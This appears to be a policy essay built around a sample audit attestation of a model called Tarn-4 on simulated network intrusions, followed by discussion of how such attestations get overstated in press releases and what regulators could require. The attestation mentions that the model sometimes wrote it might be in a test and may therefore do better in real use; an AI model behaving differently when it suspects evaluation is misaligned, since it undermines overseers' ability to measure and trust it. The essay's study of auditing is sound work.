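> Larkfield tested the 1 March version of Tarn-4 between 3 and 14 March. The national AI institute assigned us to this work and paid us from a levy on developers. Tarn did not choose the tasks or see them in advance. With the model's safeguards switched off, we gave it five attempts at each of 50 simulated network intrusions, drawn at random from a pool of 2,000. It completed nine, or 18 per cent. On the whole pool it would probably have completed between 10 and 31 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). Clause 7.2 of the national cyber standard permits a score of up to 30 per cent on a sample of 50, so the model meets that clause. Tarn did not give us its training records or access to the model's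 internal activity, and we cannot confirm that customers receive the version we tested. In 11 of 250 attempts the model wrote that it might be in a test, so it may do better in real use. We did not test for help with biological or chemical weapons, for harmful actions that nobody requested, or any product built on Tarn-4. We have no opinion on whether Tarn-4 is safe. This attestation expires on 14 September, or earlier if Tarn changes the model or gives it new tools, or if we learn of a method that raises its score above 30 per cent.

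Another team could repeat this test and show that Larkfield was wrong. A bank's security staff could see how uncertain the result was and that the auditor had only about level-one access, but a school would learn almost nothing it needed.

Tarn's press office would probably write something shorter, such as "Independent auditors certify Tarn-4 under national cyber standard". Every word in that headline has some basis, but it is misleading because the model met only one clause. A newspaper could easily shorten it again to "certified safe", and few customers would open the document containing Larkfield's disclaimer. Visitors to websites with the TRUSTe seal seem to have treated a similarly narrow certificate as a reason for general trust.

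The 2026 legislation does little about this. California's disclaimer will appear on a state website. The FRONTIER Act penalises misleading statements in the reports developers file but leaves their advertising to general consumer law. Legislators could require any developer that mentions an attestation to give the result, the main omissions and the expiry date in the same place. They couldn't impose that on newspapers, at least in the United States, where the constitution protects the press.

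Larkfield could also leave out the sentence about clause 7.2. Tarn would then have no pass to announce, and it might not want to advertise that its model had broken into nine simulated networks. But buyers could no longer compare the result with an agreed limit, and fewer developers would volunteer for the test. If the sentence stays in, the institute should keep a public register of current and lapsed attestations and make Tarn link to it. Otherwise the press release could still be on Tarn's website in October, a month after the attestation expired.
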